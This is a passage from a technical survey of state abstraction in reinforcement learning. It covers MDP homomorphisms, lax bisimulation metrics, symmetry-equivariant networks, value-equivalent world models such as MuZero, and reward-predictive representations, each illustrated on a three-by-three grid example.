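This reflection is not a symmetry under the column reward, because it sends the bottom-right cell, which has reward 1, to the top-left cell, which has reward 0. The column agent's task has a different symmetry, which flips the grid top to bottom and swaps up with down. The corner agent's task lacks this symmetry because the flip moves the rewarded corner. So the two agents can't treat the same situations as mirror images, although they are in the same grid.

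Symmetries also arise when objects are interchangeable. Ravindran describes blocks that have both colours and labels. An agent that has to fetch a green block can ignore the labels, so exchanging two blocks' labels doesn't affect the task. If it has to fetch the block labelled B, it can ignore the colours but not the labels.

Reflecting the grid across its diagonal turns the column problem into the row problem. "Always right" becomes "always up", and each cell has the same optimal value as its reflection. The two agents therefore face the same problem up to relabelling, and both reduce it to three abstract states in a line, although neither agent's abstract state carries any information about the other's. Because the reduced problems match perfectly, comparing their structure alone would not reveal that one agent tracks columns and the other tracks rows.

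Some mergers do not come from a symmetry. The column agent's top-to-bottom flip merges only the top and bottom cells of each column, which leaves six classes, while bisimulation merges the whole column and leaves three. Homomorphisms allow both kinds of merger. Ravindran finds the smallest homomorphic image by refining a partition of state–action pairs, much as one finds the coarsest bisimulation. This takes polynomial time if the states and actions are listed explicitly.

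### When the match is only approximate

Exact homomorphisms are as fragile as exact bisimulations. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008), in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, replace them with a distance, the lax bisimulation metric. It first compares state–action pairs. With unit weight on the reward,

$$\delta\big((s,a),(u,b)\big)=|R(s,a)-R(u,b)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid u,b)\big).$$

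To compare two states, take each action in either state and find its closest counterpart in the other. The distance between the states is set by the action with the worst match:

$$d(s,u)=\max\Big\{\max_a\min_b\,\delta\big((s,a),(u,b)\big),\ \max_b\min_a\,\delta\big((s,a),(u,b)\big)\Big\}.$$

Taylor and colleagues prove that this distance is zero exactly when some homomorphism merges the two states. They also prove that it is at least the difference between the two states' optimal values and at most their distance under the ordinary bisimulation metric.

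The two metrics can give very different distances. Under the corner reward, the ordinary metric puts (2,3) and (3,2) 9 apart, out of a maximum of 10, while the lax metric puts them 0 apart. The ordinary distance is large because an agent that keeps moving right reaches the corner if it starts from one cell but pushes against a wall forever if it starts from the other.

Relabelling actions can also reduce the distance between states that don't match exactly. Under the column reward, the middle and right columns are 10 apart in the ordinary metric and 5.26 apart in the lax metric. The hardest action to match is a move left from the middle column, and the best match from the right column is also a move left. These moves lead to the left and middle columns, which give the same reward. From there, the hardest action to match is a move right from the middle column, and matching it with a move right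 from the left column leads back to the original pair. The reward gap of 1 therefore recurs every second step instead of every step, which gives a distance of $1/(1-0.9^2)=5.26$. This is still far above the true difference in value, which is 1.

Taylor and colleagues tested the lax metric on a cross with four arms of six cells each and a reward in the centre, where moves went in the intended direction with probability 0.8. As they loosened the tolerance for merging, the 25 states quickly fell to 6 or 7 classes, close to the natural grouping by distance from the centre. The ordinary metric first merged neighbouring cells, which can behave quite differently. For a given tolerance, the lax metric's guarantee on the merged problem's values is twice as loose, but it still merged far more states than the ordinary metric after they halved its tolerance to compensate.

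This version needed a finite list of states. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues, 2023) extended homomorphisms to continuous states and actions. Its method used the lax metric to train a network that learns the two maps and the policy together, and outperformed strong baselines on control from camera images.

### Building a symmetry into a network

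A designer who already knows a symmetry can build it in. In the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a pole that falls to the left calls for the mirror image of the response to one that falls to the right. van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, built networks whose action probabilities swap automatically when the input is mirrored. If $L_g$ transforms a layer's input and $K_g$ its output, they replace the layer's weights $W$ with the average

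$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}K_g^{-1}WL_g$$

over the group $G$ of symmetries. For a mirror symmetry, this averages the weights with their own mirrored version. Whatever the network learns about a pole falling left then applies at once to one falling right.

These networks learned faster than ordinary ones on the pole task, a small predator–prey grid and the video game Pong. In Pong they also beat ordinary networks trained on mirrored copies of the data. The difference was much smaller in the game Breakout. The designer has to supply the symmetry, although later methods relax this requirement. For example, *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a network that learns approximate symmetries and weights them by where they apply. Each symmetry pairs a transformation of the network's features with a relabelling of actions.

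*Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park et al., 2025) shows that when a designer imposes a symmetry that the reward lacks, this amounts to averaging rewards and transitions over state-action pairs that the symmetry treats as equivalent. The averaging causes errors in the optimal action values, which can spread to states where the symmetry does hold. These errors are at most the largest one-step error divided by $1-\gamma$.

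Suppose a designer forces the diagonal reflection on the column agent. Four cells, two in the right column and two in the top row, now appear to give a reward of 0.5 instead of 1 or 0. The one-step error is 0.5, so the bound is 5. The largest actual error in a state's optimal value is 0.95, which is enough to change what the agent does. From the middle cell of the left column, it now prefers to go up, towards the apparent rewards of 0.5 in the top row. It reaches the right column in three steps instead of two, and its return is 7.29 instead of 8.1.

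Chang and colleagues address this by training two predictors of what happens next, only one of which must respect the symmetry. Where their predictions differ greatly, the agent uses ordinary value estimates instead. In grid worlds, locomotion and robot manipulation, this method did better than imposing the symmetry everywhere or loosening it everywhere.

### How much experience a symmetry saves

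*Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the benefit by bounding the number of episodes in which a learner's policy falls short of the best by more than $\epsilon$. The standard upper bound grows with the number of state–action pairs in the original MDP, but for a learner that uses a symmetry, it can grow with the number in the smaller MDP instead. On a ring of $N$ positions that all look alike after rotation, this divides the bound by $N$. A lower bound shrinks in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances* (2025) derives this kind of reduction for kernel methods, which use a measure of similarity to generalise between situations.

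Mazouz and colleagues' general formula divides the number of states by the number of mirror images each state has. This is exact only if every state has the same number. On the grid, the three diagonal cells are their own mirror images, so the nine states reduce to six, whereas the formula gives four and a half.

In experiments on the ring, the symmetric learner had no advantage at 5 positions. At 35 positions, it needed 1,351 steps and the ordinary learner needed 6,207. At 40, the figures were 2,157 and 177,334. These savings are about 5-fold and 82-fold, whereas the theory suggests 35-fold and 40-fold. The sudden jump probably occurred because the ordinary learner had begun to fail altogether, so the results support the theory's prediction that savings grow with the ring better than its prediction of how fast they grow. On simulated Rubik's cubes, an ordinary learner and one that first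 turned each cube to a standard orientation both solved almost every 3×3 cube. On 5×5 cubes, the ordinary learner succeeded 43% of the time and the other learner 84%.

### Refining the abstraction during learning

All these methods fix the abstraction's level of detail in advance or leave it to training. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proposes a rule for changing it as the agent learns. The error in the agent's values is at most

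$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\big(\text{learning error}+\text{abstraction error}\big).$$

The learning error measures how far the current values are from solving the abstract problem. The abstraction error uses a lax distance to measure how far states are from the states that represent them. While the learning error is larger, a more detailed abstraction would help little. Once it has fallen to the size of the abstraction error, further learning at the same level of detail is mostly wasted, and the agent should refine the abstraction.

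Rosas uses rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, to produce abstractions at every level of detail. The method minimises the number of bits kept about states and actions plus $\beta$ times the average distortion. A small $\beta$ gives a coarse abstraction, and the agent raises $\beta$ step by step to refine it. The map to abstract states can be random, so a state need not belong wholly to one class.

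Rosas tested the rule on three small problems: moving between four rooms, driving a taxi to pick up and drop off a passenger, and fetching a key to open a door. The last three columns give the size of each abstraction as a fraction of the original number of state–action pairs.

| Problem | State–action pairs | Bisimulation | Homomorphism | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 1,664 | 1.0 | 0.952 | 0.318 |
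| Taxi | 3,006 | 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.159 |
| Door and key | 1,165 | 1.0 | 0.201 | 0.133 |

Bisimulation gave no reduction in any of these tasks. Relabelling actions removed two thirds of the state-action pairs in the taxi problem and four fifths in the key problem, which suggests that methods with fixed action labels miss much of the equivalence in such tasks. The adaptive figures are not strictly comparable because they measure information instead of counting classes. They also come from the first abstraction that allowed optimal performance, whereas a homomorphism preserves the value of every action, including bad ones.

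The savings in the four rooms came mostly from dropping information about states, while those in the taxi problem came mostly from dropping information about actions, since picking up and dropping off matter only in a few situations. So far the method works only on problems small enough to list in a table, and it needs an estimate of the distances, and hence of the reward, before it can compress.

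## World models that predict only what matters for reward: value equivalence and MuZero

Bisimulation and homomorphisms start from a known MDP and merge its states. A learner seldom knows the MDP, but it can learn a world model, which predicts what follows from each action, and plan with that. It must then decide which consequences to predict. A model of a city street could predict every pixel of the next camera image, or only what affects the driver's route. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) counts both as world models because it requires a model to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. When that purpose is to earn a particular reward, the theory of value equivalence specifies how much the model may get wrong.

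### Equal Bellman updates

The usual way to train a model is to maximize the likelihood of the observed transitions, regardless of how the model will be used. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should instead train its model to be useful for planning. Many planning methods start with a value estimate $v$ and repeatedly update it using the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. For a policy $\pi$, this update is called the Bellman operator, $T_\pi$.

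A model has its own rewards and transition probabilities, and therefore its own operator, $\tilde T_\pi$. Choose some policies, $\Pi$, and some functions of the state, $\mathcal V$. The model is value equivalent to the environment for this choice if

$$\tilde T_\pi v=T_\pi v\qquad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal V.$$

The model's transitions can be wrong as long as these updates are correct. Suppose the updates must be correct for every policy on the grid but only one function, the optimal values under the column reward, which are 8.1, 9 and 10 for the left, middle and right columns. In the real grid, a move right from the left column leads to a cell worth 9. A model could send the agent to any cell in the middle column, even one in a different row. It could also send the agent back to the left column with probability 0.526 and to the right column with probability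 0.474, because these outcomes are worth 9 on average. This last model would violate bisimulation because it gives the wrong probability of reaching each column.

*VPFlow* (2026) uses this freedom for agents that learn from recorded data to reach goals. Its model only has to predict a state with the same value for the current goal as the true next state. For a column agent, the model could predict any cell in the correct column.

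This freedom is most useful when a model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues prove that the model with the highest likelihood may not be value equivalent even when another model of the same size is. On the grid, a small model trained on likelihood might make errors about both rows and columns, when it could have predicted the columns exactly.

### From many models to one

Each added policy or function places another condition on the model, so the set of acceptable models can only shrink or stay the same. The set always includes the true model if the agent can represent it. A model that gives the right updates for two functions also gives them for any weighted sum of the two, so a new function can shrink the set only if it is linearly independent of the others.

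For $m$ suitably independent policies and $k$ independent functions, and with the rewards known, Grimm and colleagues show that the dimension of the set is at most

$$|\mathcal S|\big(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|-mk\big),$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions. On the grid, a model consists of $9\times4\times9=324$ transition probabilities. Each pairing of a policy with a function gives nine linear equations, one per cell. The four policies "always up", "always down", "always left" and "always right" cover every action. Paired with nine independent functions, they give 324 equations, which only the true grid satisfies.

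Eight functions are enough because probabilities sum to one, so any model gets constant functions right. Two of the eight can be the optimal value function and the function that is 1 in the right column and 0 elsewhere. Together with the constants, these two generate every function that depends only on the column, so a model that gets them right must give the right chances of reaching each column. It can still get the rows wrong. Ruling that out takes six more functions that vary by row, which a planner that works only with the columns never uses.

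### Proper value equivalence

It isn't obvious which functions an agent should include. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) removes this choice by requiring only that each policy in $\Pi$ have the same value function in the model as in the environment. Repeatedly applying a policy's Bellman operator converges to that policy's value function from any starting function, so only the set of policies matters. Equivalently, a single update in the model must leave each policy's true value function $v_\pi$ unchanged, so that $\tilde T_\pi v_\pi=v_\pi$.

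Suppose an agent with the column reward has a model in which "left" leaves it in place, while the other three actions work as they do in the real grid. The policy "always right" never uses the faulty action, so the model gives it the correct values and is properly value equivalent with respect to this policy. But for "always left", starting in the right column, the model predicts a reward of 1 at every step and a value of 10. In the real grid, the agent gets 1 before it leaves the column and nothing afterwards, so the true value is 1.

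This error can spoil planning. In the model, all four actions in the right column are worth 10, so a planner may well choose "left" there. The real agent would then move back and forth between the right and middle columns and collect a reward only every second step. Starting from the right column, its discounted return would be $1/(1-0.9^2)=5.26$ instead of 10.

Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model gives the right value for every policy, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. The guarantee still holds if the model gives the right values only for deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state. Leaving out even one deterministic policy removes the guarantee, because it might be the only optimal policy.

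There can still be many models that match the values of every policy, because different futures can have the same value. Suppose the grid had two inescapable pits with no reward. Every policy would have a value of zero in both, so a model could send the agent into the wrong pit and still be right about the value of every policy. Grimm and colleagues found less obvious cases in a version of Four Rooms, a standard maze, where moves have random outcomes. They trained a model to match the values of all policies and then ran the optimal policy in it. The simulated agent made many diagonal moves, which are impossible in the maze, but these errors balanced out in the values.

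The grid without pits leaves much less freedom. A model could move the agent between columns correctly but put it in a random row after each move. Under the column reward, this model gives the right value for every policy that chooses by column alone. But it gives the wrong value for a policy that goes right in the top row and left in the other two. In the real grid, an agent that follows this policy from the top-left cell reaches the right column and stays there, for a value of 8.1. In the model, the agent soon lands in a lower row and turns back, so the value is lower. If the column reward is known, one can show that comparing all deterministic policies in this way rules out every model except the true grid.

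So even under the column reward, a model may ignore rows only if the policies it has to evaluate ignore them too. The $Q^\pi$-irrelevance of Li, Walsh and Littman has the same restriction, since it considers only policies that treat merged states alike. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that if a state feature, such as the background of an image, never affects the value of any policy in the set, a properly value equivalent model can give that feature any dynamics.

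The reward also affects how many models remain. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) note in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that in a maze with one goal, an action's optimal value shows how far from the goal the action leads, but not which of several equally distant cells it reaches. Under the corner reward, cells (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1) are all worth 8.1, so optimal values do not distinguish a move to one from a move to another. But if moves are deterministic and no two states have the same value, the values for a single reward are enough to identify where every action leads.

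### How MuZero works

The best-known agent of this kind, MuZero, came a year before the principle had its name. Its predecessor at DeepMind, AlphaZero, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by searching through possible continuations, but it needed the rules of each game to do so. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules with three learned functions:

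$$z^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad (r^k,z^k)=g(z^{k-1},a^k),\qquad (p^k,v^k)=f(z^k).$$

The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into a hidden state $z^0$, which is a large array of numbers. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ takes any hidden state and estimates its value $v$ and a policy $p$, which gives the probability of each action.

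To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures with $z^0$ at its root. Each simulation starts at the root and follows the tree downwards. At a node with hidden state $z$, it takes the action that maximises

$$Q(z,a)+c\,p(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average value that earlier simulations found for the action, $N$ is the number of times they tried it, and $c$ is a weight that changes slowly as the search grows. The second term favours actions that have a high probability under the predicted policy and that the search has seldom tried. When a simulation takes an action from a node for the first time, $g$ computes the new hidden state and reward, and $f$ estimates that state's value. The search then uses the reward and value to update the averages along the path back to the root. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game,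 MuZero samples an action, with higher probability for those the search tried more often at the root.

Training starts from a stretch of recorded play. MuZero encodes the first position and applies the dynamics function for $K=5$ steps, using the actions the agent really took. The loss adds up three errors at every step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k},r^k)+\ell^v(G_{t+k},v^k)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},p^k)\Big]+c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

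The predicted reward should match the observed reward, $u$. The predicted value should match a target, $G$, which is the final result in board games. In Atari games, $G$ is the rewards over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of the value after them. The predicted policy should match $\pi$, the proportion of the search's tries that went to each action. The last term only keeps the network's weights, $\theta$, small.

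No term in the loss requires the hidden state to reproduce the observation or match the true state of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can invent whatever internal rules make its planning most accurate. If a column agent used this method, the loss would not train it to encode its row, as long as its search treated all rows alike.

MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength at Go and matched it at chess and shogi. On the standard set of 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041%, where 100% matches a human tester. The best earlier agent, the model-free R2D2, scored 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 games. A more data-efficient version of MuZero, which re-ran the search on old games to produce new training targets, reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames of play, compared with 431% for the best earlier method.

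Planning helped more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, but with ten seconds per move it still did as well as a search using the real rules. In Atari, performance stopped improving at around 100 simulations, and even a single simulation, which amounts to following the predicted policy, gave good results. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may have been less accurate in Atari.

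The theory partly explains why this kind of training works. Grimm and colleagues analysed a simplified version of MuZero's loss and showed that, under a mild smoothness assumption, the square of the proper value equivalence error is at most a constant times the loss. Reducing the loss therefore lowers the bound on this error, but only for the policy that collects the data. The guarantee of optimal planning requires proper value equivalence for all deterministic policies. To narrow the gap, they also trained the model to predict the values of stored past policies correctly, which produced a small but significant improvement in the median Atari score.

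### What MuZero's model gets right

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether trained agents have value equivalent models in practice. They trained 30 agents for 100,000 steps on the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, 30 for 1 million steps on a deterministic version of the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, and 20 for 500,000 steps on the Atari game Breakout. They then gave each learned model a sequence of actions and compared the discounted reward it predicted with the reward the same actions earned in the real game.

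The models' errors for their own agent's policy were close to zero over a few steps but grew steadily with the length of the prediction. They grew even within the lengths used in training, which were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their data.

Errors were larger for unfamiliar behaviour. He and colleagues tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In all three games, the less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error in its predicted reward. They also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate about the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were badly wrong about later policies.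 The pattern was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the rewards of different policies to diverge. Such errors limit planning, because a search cannot find a better policy if the model gives that policy the wrong value.

To see how much the model contributed to planning, He and colleagues changed the search to play out random actions inside the model instead of using the learned value estimates. They ran this search both with the agent's predicted policy as a guide and with all actions favoured equally. Without the guide, planning with the learned model worked somewhat in Cart Pole, though much less well than planning with the real rules, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the guide and enough simulations, the search improved on the predicted policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the gain was small compared with the gain from using the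 real rules. In Breakout, the search never did better than the predicted policy alone.

In AlphaZero, the predicted policy saves time by directing the search to promising moves. He and colleagues found that in MuZero it also keeps the search where the model is accurate. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, the guided search stayed closer to the agent's usual actions than the unguided search did, and the model made smaller errors on the sequences that the guided search explored. Similarly, in the grid model with the faulty "left", a predicted policy that strongly favoured "right" would seldom let the search try "left", so the false value of 10 would do little harm.

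These results come from short predictions in three fairly simple deterministic games, whereas in Go the learned model continued to work in searches far larger than those used in training. The two results are compatible because the Go searches were guided in the same way. He et al. suspect that the model helps mainly by giving the network a more powerful way to compute values and policies, and less by simulating alternatives. If so, MuZero's model is specific to the agent's behaviour as well as to its reward, and is therefore narrower than the theory of optimal planning would permit.

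### When outcomes are random

MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, but many environments are stochastic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2022 extension that inserts an "afterstate" between the agent's action and the next state, like the point in a board game where a player has moved but not yet rolled the dice. Randomness also causes a separate problem in the loss.

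In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) treat MuZero's loss as part of a family called value-aware model learning, which Amir-massoud Farahmand and co-workers began in 2017. These methods train a model on the errors it causes in values instead of on its errors about states. Voelcker and colleagues prove that the usual losses are not calibrated for models that generate random outcomes, meaning that a model with the lowest possible loss can still give the wrong values.

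Suppose that on the grid, a move right from the middle column succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in place. The values of the middle and right columns are fixed at 9 and 10, so the expected value after the move is 9.8. In training, the learner draws one outcome from its model and one from the environment, and squares the difference in their values. Since the two values differ by 1, the average loss equals the probability that the outcomes differ. This is $2\times0.8\times0.2=0.32$ for a model with the correct probability, and 0.2 for a model in which the move always succeeds. The wrong model has the lower loss, although it gives an expected value of 10 instead of 9.8.

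The average loss is the squared error in the expected value plus the variance of the value in the environment and in the model. The learner can't change the environment's variance, but it can lower the loss by making its model less random than the world. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several outcomes from the model, estimating the variance of their values and subtracting it. In the example, the correct model's loss falls to 0.16, while the other model's stays at 0.2.

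MuZero also uses this loss to train the value estimates, and the correction is not enough for that purpose. If the model's outcome lands in the right column while the real agent stays in the middle one, training pulls the estimated value of the right column towards that of the middle column, even if the model is perfect. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the values with a standard method.

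Deterministic models avoid both problems and are less restrictive than they might seem. Under certain continuity conditions, some deterministic model of hidden states always gives the right expected value one step ahead, even in a random environment. A hidden state need not correspond to any real situation, so in the example the model could move to a hidden state worth 9.8, although no cell has that value. The proof shows only that such a model exists, and training may not find it.

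In tests on 1,000 small random MDPs, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except where transitions were almost deterministic. On seven difficult tasks with a simulated humanoid or dog, the correction clearly improved MuZero-style training for the humanoid but made little difference for the dog. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones for the dog, even though the simulator has no randomness. Voelcker and colleagues think this is because stochastic models make it harder for the value estimates to exploit model errors.

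Predicting costs, which are negative rewards, is provably enough to learn near-optimal control in the classic linear quadratic Gaussian problem. In this problem, a hidden state changes linearly with random noise, the agent receives noisy measurements, and costs are quadratic. In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that a MuZero-style method finds a nearly optimal controller. Its excess cost shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of time steps of data.

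Tian and colleagues also found a weakness in predicting only one step ahead. Rotating the coordinates of the hidden state doesn't change the costs, so the learner may describe the current state and the next one in coordinates that don't match. They add a step that aligns the coordinates, whereas MuZero avoids the problem by predicting several steps ahead.

The proof relies on conditions that rarely hold for MuZero's agents. The learner collects data with random control inputs, which cover the whole system, instead of following one policy. Tian and colleagues also assume that every dimension of the state eventually affects the cost. Under these conditions, predicting costs recovers the full state up to a change of coordinates, because no part of the state is irrelevant. This assumption would fail for the column agent, whose row never affects its reward under "always right" or random moves.

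### Value models and observation models compared

The main alternative to MuZero's approach trains a model to reconstruct what the agent observes. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version of Dreamer, the leading agent of this type. Its encoder compresses each image into discrete codes. The model learns to predict the next codes and the reward, and a decoder learns to rebuild the image from the codes and the model's memory. Dreamer acts without search, using a policy trained on imagined sequences of up to 16 steps.

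With a single configuration, Dreamer outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, and it was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations. So a model can be extremely effective even if it uses capacity to represent details that don't matter for reward, such as clouds and wallpaper. These results don't show that reconstruction explains Dreamer's success, because Dreamer differs from MuZero in many other ways.

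*Dream to Control* (2019), which introduced the first version of Dreamer, makes a more direct comparison by varying how the model is trained while keeping the rest of the agent the same. Reconstructing pixels worked better on most tasks than contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell matching observations from others, and predicting rewards alone was not sufficient. One likely reason is that each step provides thousands of pixel values to learn from but only one reward. Tian and colleagues find the same trade-off in their linear problem, where learning from costs needs more data than learning from observations.

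Developers of value-based agents have responded by adding other training signals. In *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Kang and colleagues (2022) trained a model to give each imagined state the same action values as the corresponding real state. Because value estimates are poor early in training, they also trained the imagined state's representation to resemble the real one's. EfficientZero (2021), a successor to MuZero, added a similar term to MuZero's loss and became the first agent to exceed human performance on an Atari benchmark that allows very little play. In experiments by Voelcker and colleagues, agents trained without such a term made hardly any progress on the humanoid tasks.

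Recent robotics results are similar. *GigaBrain-0.5M\** (2026) uses a world model to help train a robot's policy. The version of the model that predicted only values was the fastest, at 0.11 seconds per prediction, but it was less accurate. The paper attributes this to training on values alone, which doesn't make full use of the model's ability to predict the future.

The additional signal can come from predicting the model's own next internal representation instead of the image. In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) removed the decoder from Dreamer and trained the model this way. The resulting agent matched Dreamer on Crafter, a survival game on which earlier versions without reconstruction had done worse. Luo and colleagues also found, in their comparison of metric methods, that this kind of self-prediction filtered out noise well. But the signal doesn't come from the reward, so a column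 agent trained this way might keep track of its row simply because the row is easy to predict.

These results suggest that reward is a sound standard for deciding what a model must get right, but a weak signal for training the model. They don't show that the model needs the extra information after training.

Accurate prediction does not guarantee good planning either. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes a world model, written as computer code, that matched the real environment to within one part in a billion everywhere the test had sampled. The model lacked a rule that applied only outside the sampled cases, and planning with it earned almost none of the available reward. Weighting the errors by their effect on value would not have helped, because none of the samples involved the missing rule.

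## The view that the range of tasks fixes the abstraction: learning before the reward is known

The theories so far identify which differences matter for one given reward, but many agents have no single reward. A household robot may have to lay the table today and look for lost keys tomorrow, and its designers can't list every request in advance. If it had learned only what laying tables requires, it would have to learn again from scratch to find the keys. The second view is therefore that a capable learner should keep every distinction that any of its possible tasks could require.

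Suppose an agent on the grid will get either the column reward or the row reward but doesn't yet know which. It must distinguish columns for one and rows for the other. The coarsest partition that refines both is their common refinement, which puts two cells together only if both partitions do. No two cells share both a column and a row, so an agent that prepares for both tasks can't merge any cells and needs nine classes, although three would be enough for either task alone.

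When moves have random outcomes, even the common refinement can be too coarse, because combining two rewards can require a distinction that neither requires alone. Suppose two doors lead into the grid from outside. The first drops the agent in the top-right or the bottom-left cell, each with probability one half. The second drops it in the top-left or the bottom-right cell, with the same probabilities. Both doors give equal chances of the left and right columns and equal chances of the top and bottom rows, so they are bisimilar under the column reward and under the row reward. But an agent that receives the sum of the two rewards should prefer the second door, which is worth 18.1 on arrival, while the first is worth 17.33.

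### What carries over to a new task

Lehnert, Littman and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, compared two standards for an abstraction that an agent will reuse. A reward-maximizing abstraction lets the agent earn as much as possible in the task where it learned the abstraction. A reward-predictive abstraction lets it predict the expected rewards from any state $s$ under any sequence of actions:

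$$\mathbb E[(R_1,\dots,R_t)\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_t]=\mathbb E[(R_1,\dots,R_t)\mid \phi(s),a_1,\dots,a_t].$$

Their main example is also a three-by-three grid with a rewarding right column, although in theirs the agent earns the reward by entering the column. To predict rewards, the agent must distinguish the three columns, but to follow the policy "always right", it needs only one class of states. In a second task, a different column gives the reward and a barrier is in a different place. An agent that kept the columns distinct can use them to plan a new policy, while one that kept only a single class can't tell whether to go left or right.

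To make sure that the result didn't depend on a learning algorithm, Lehnert and colleagues tried all 21,147 partitions of nine states. They scored each partition on one task by the reward its policy earned and by its errors in predicting rewards. They then tested the top 5% by each score on other tasks. They did this for column worlds, for 100 random MDPs that shared the same hidden three-class grouping, and for mazes with varying walls and goals. In all three settings, the partitions that predicted rewards well earned more on the new tasks, on average, than those that had earned the most on the original task.

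In a further test, an agent met 20 tasks in a row, each built from one of two hidden groupings. For each task, the agent could reuse a stored abstraction or add a new one. When it judged abstractions by how well they predicted reward, it settled on two and correctly learned that one of them fitted about 75% of the tasks. When it judged them by the reward it earned, it needed at least four or five, and with some settings it added a new one for almost every task.

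The tasks in the column worlds and the random MDPs were designed to share a grouping of states, which favours this result. The mazes are a harder test because no grouping fits them all without loss. The advantage of reward prediction shrank in the mazes when the abstraction was limited to three classes. Lehnert and colleagues also note that a column abstraction would not help in later tasks arranged in rows.

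*Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows the same limit with combination locks. The locks have 125 states, and one of their three dials doesn't affect the reward. Ignoring that dial leaves 25 states, and an agent that reused this abstraction learned a new lock of the same kind much faster. The abstraction failed on a lock where the ignored dial did affect the reward. *Reward-Predictive Clustering* (2022) points out that in such cases the agent has to go back to the original states and learn a new representation.

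A reward-predictive abstraction therefore works across tasks with different rewards when the same differences between states are irrelevant to all of them. The column and row rewards don't meet this condition.

### From future states to any reward

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that try to prepare for rewards in general. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent first learns about its environment without knowing its later tasks. When it is given a reward function, it has to act well without planning or further training.

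Most of these methods rely on the successor measure. For a policy $\pi$, it gives the expected discounted time that the agent will spend in each future state $s^+$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$M^\pi(s,a,s^+)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{s_t=s^+\}\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a,\;\pi\Big].$$

This quantity doesn't depend on any reward. Multiplying the time in each state by that state's reward, and adding up, gives the action value:

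$$Q^\pi_r(s,a)=\sum_{s^+}M^\pi(s,a,s^+)\,r(s^+).$$

An agent that starts in the bottom-left cell and always goes right spends 1 unit of discounted time there, 0.9 in the next cell and 8.1 in the bottom-right cell. Only the last of these cells gives the column reward and none gives the row reward, so the value is 8.1 under the column reward and 0 under the row reward.

So one successor measure is enough to evaluate one policy under every reward. Finding a good policy is harder, since each policy has its own measure and the grid has $4^9=262{,}144$ deterministic policies. One remedy, generalised policy improvement, is to store a few policies and choose the action that looks best under any of them. Suppose the agent has stored only "always right" and "always up" and now receives the corner reward. From the left cell of the middle row, going up once and then always right leads to the corner,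 so the agent goes up. The method works in eight of the nine cells. From the bottom-left cell, no single move followed by one of the stored policies reaches the corner, so all four actions look worthless.

With millions of states, a table of future states is too large. Successor features, which André Barreto and co-workers introduced in 2017, replace it with a short list of $d$ features of each state, $f(s)$. The agent learns the expected discounted sum of these features:

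$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t f(s_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a,\;\pi\Big].$$

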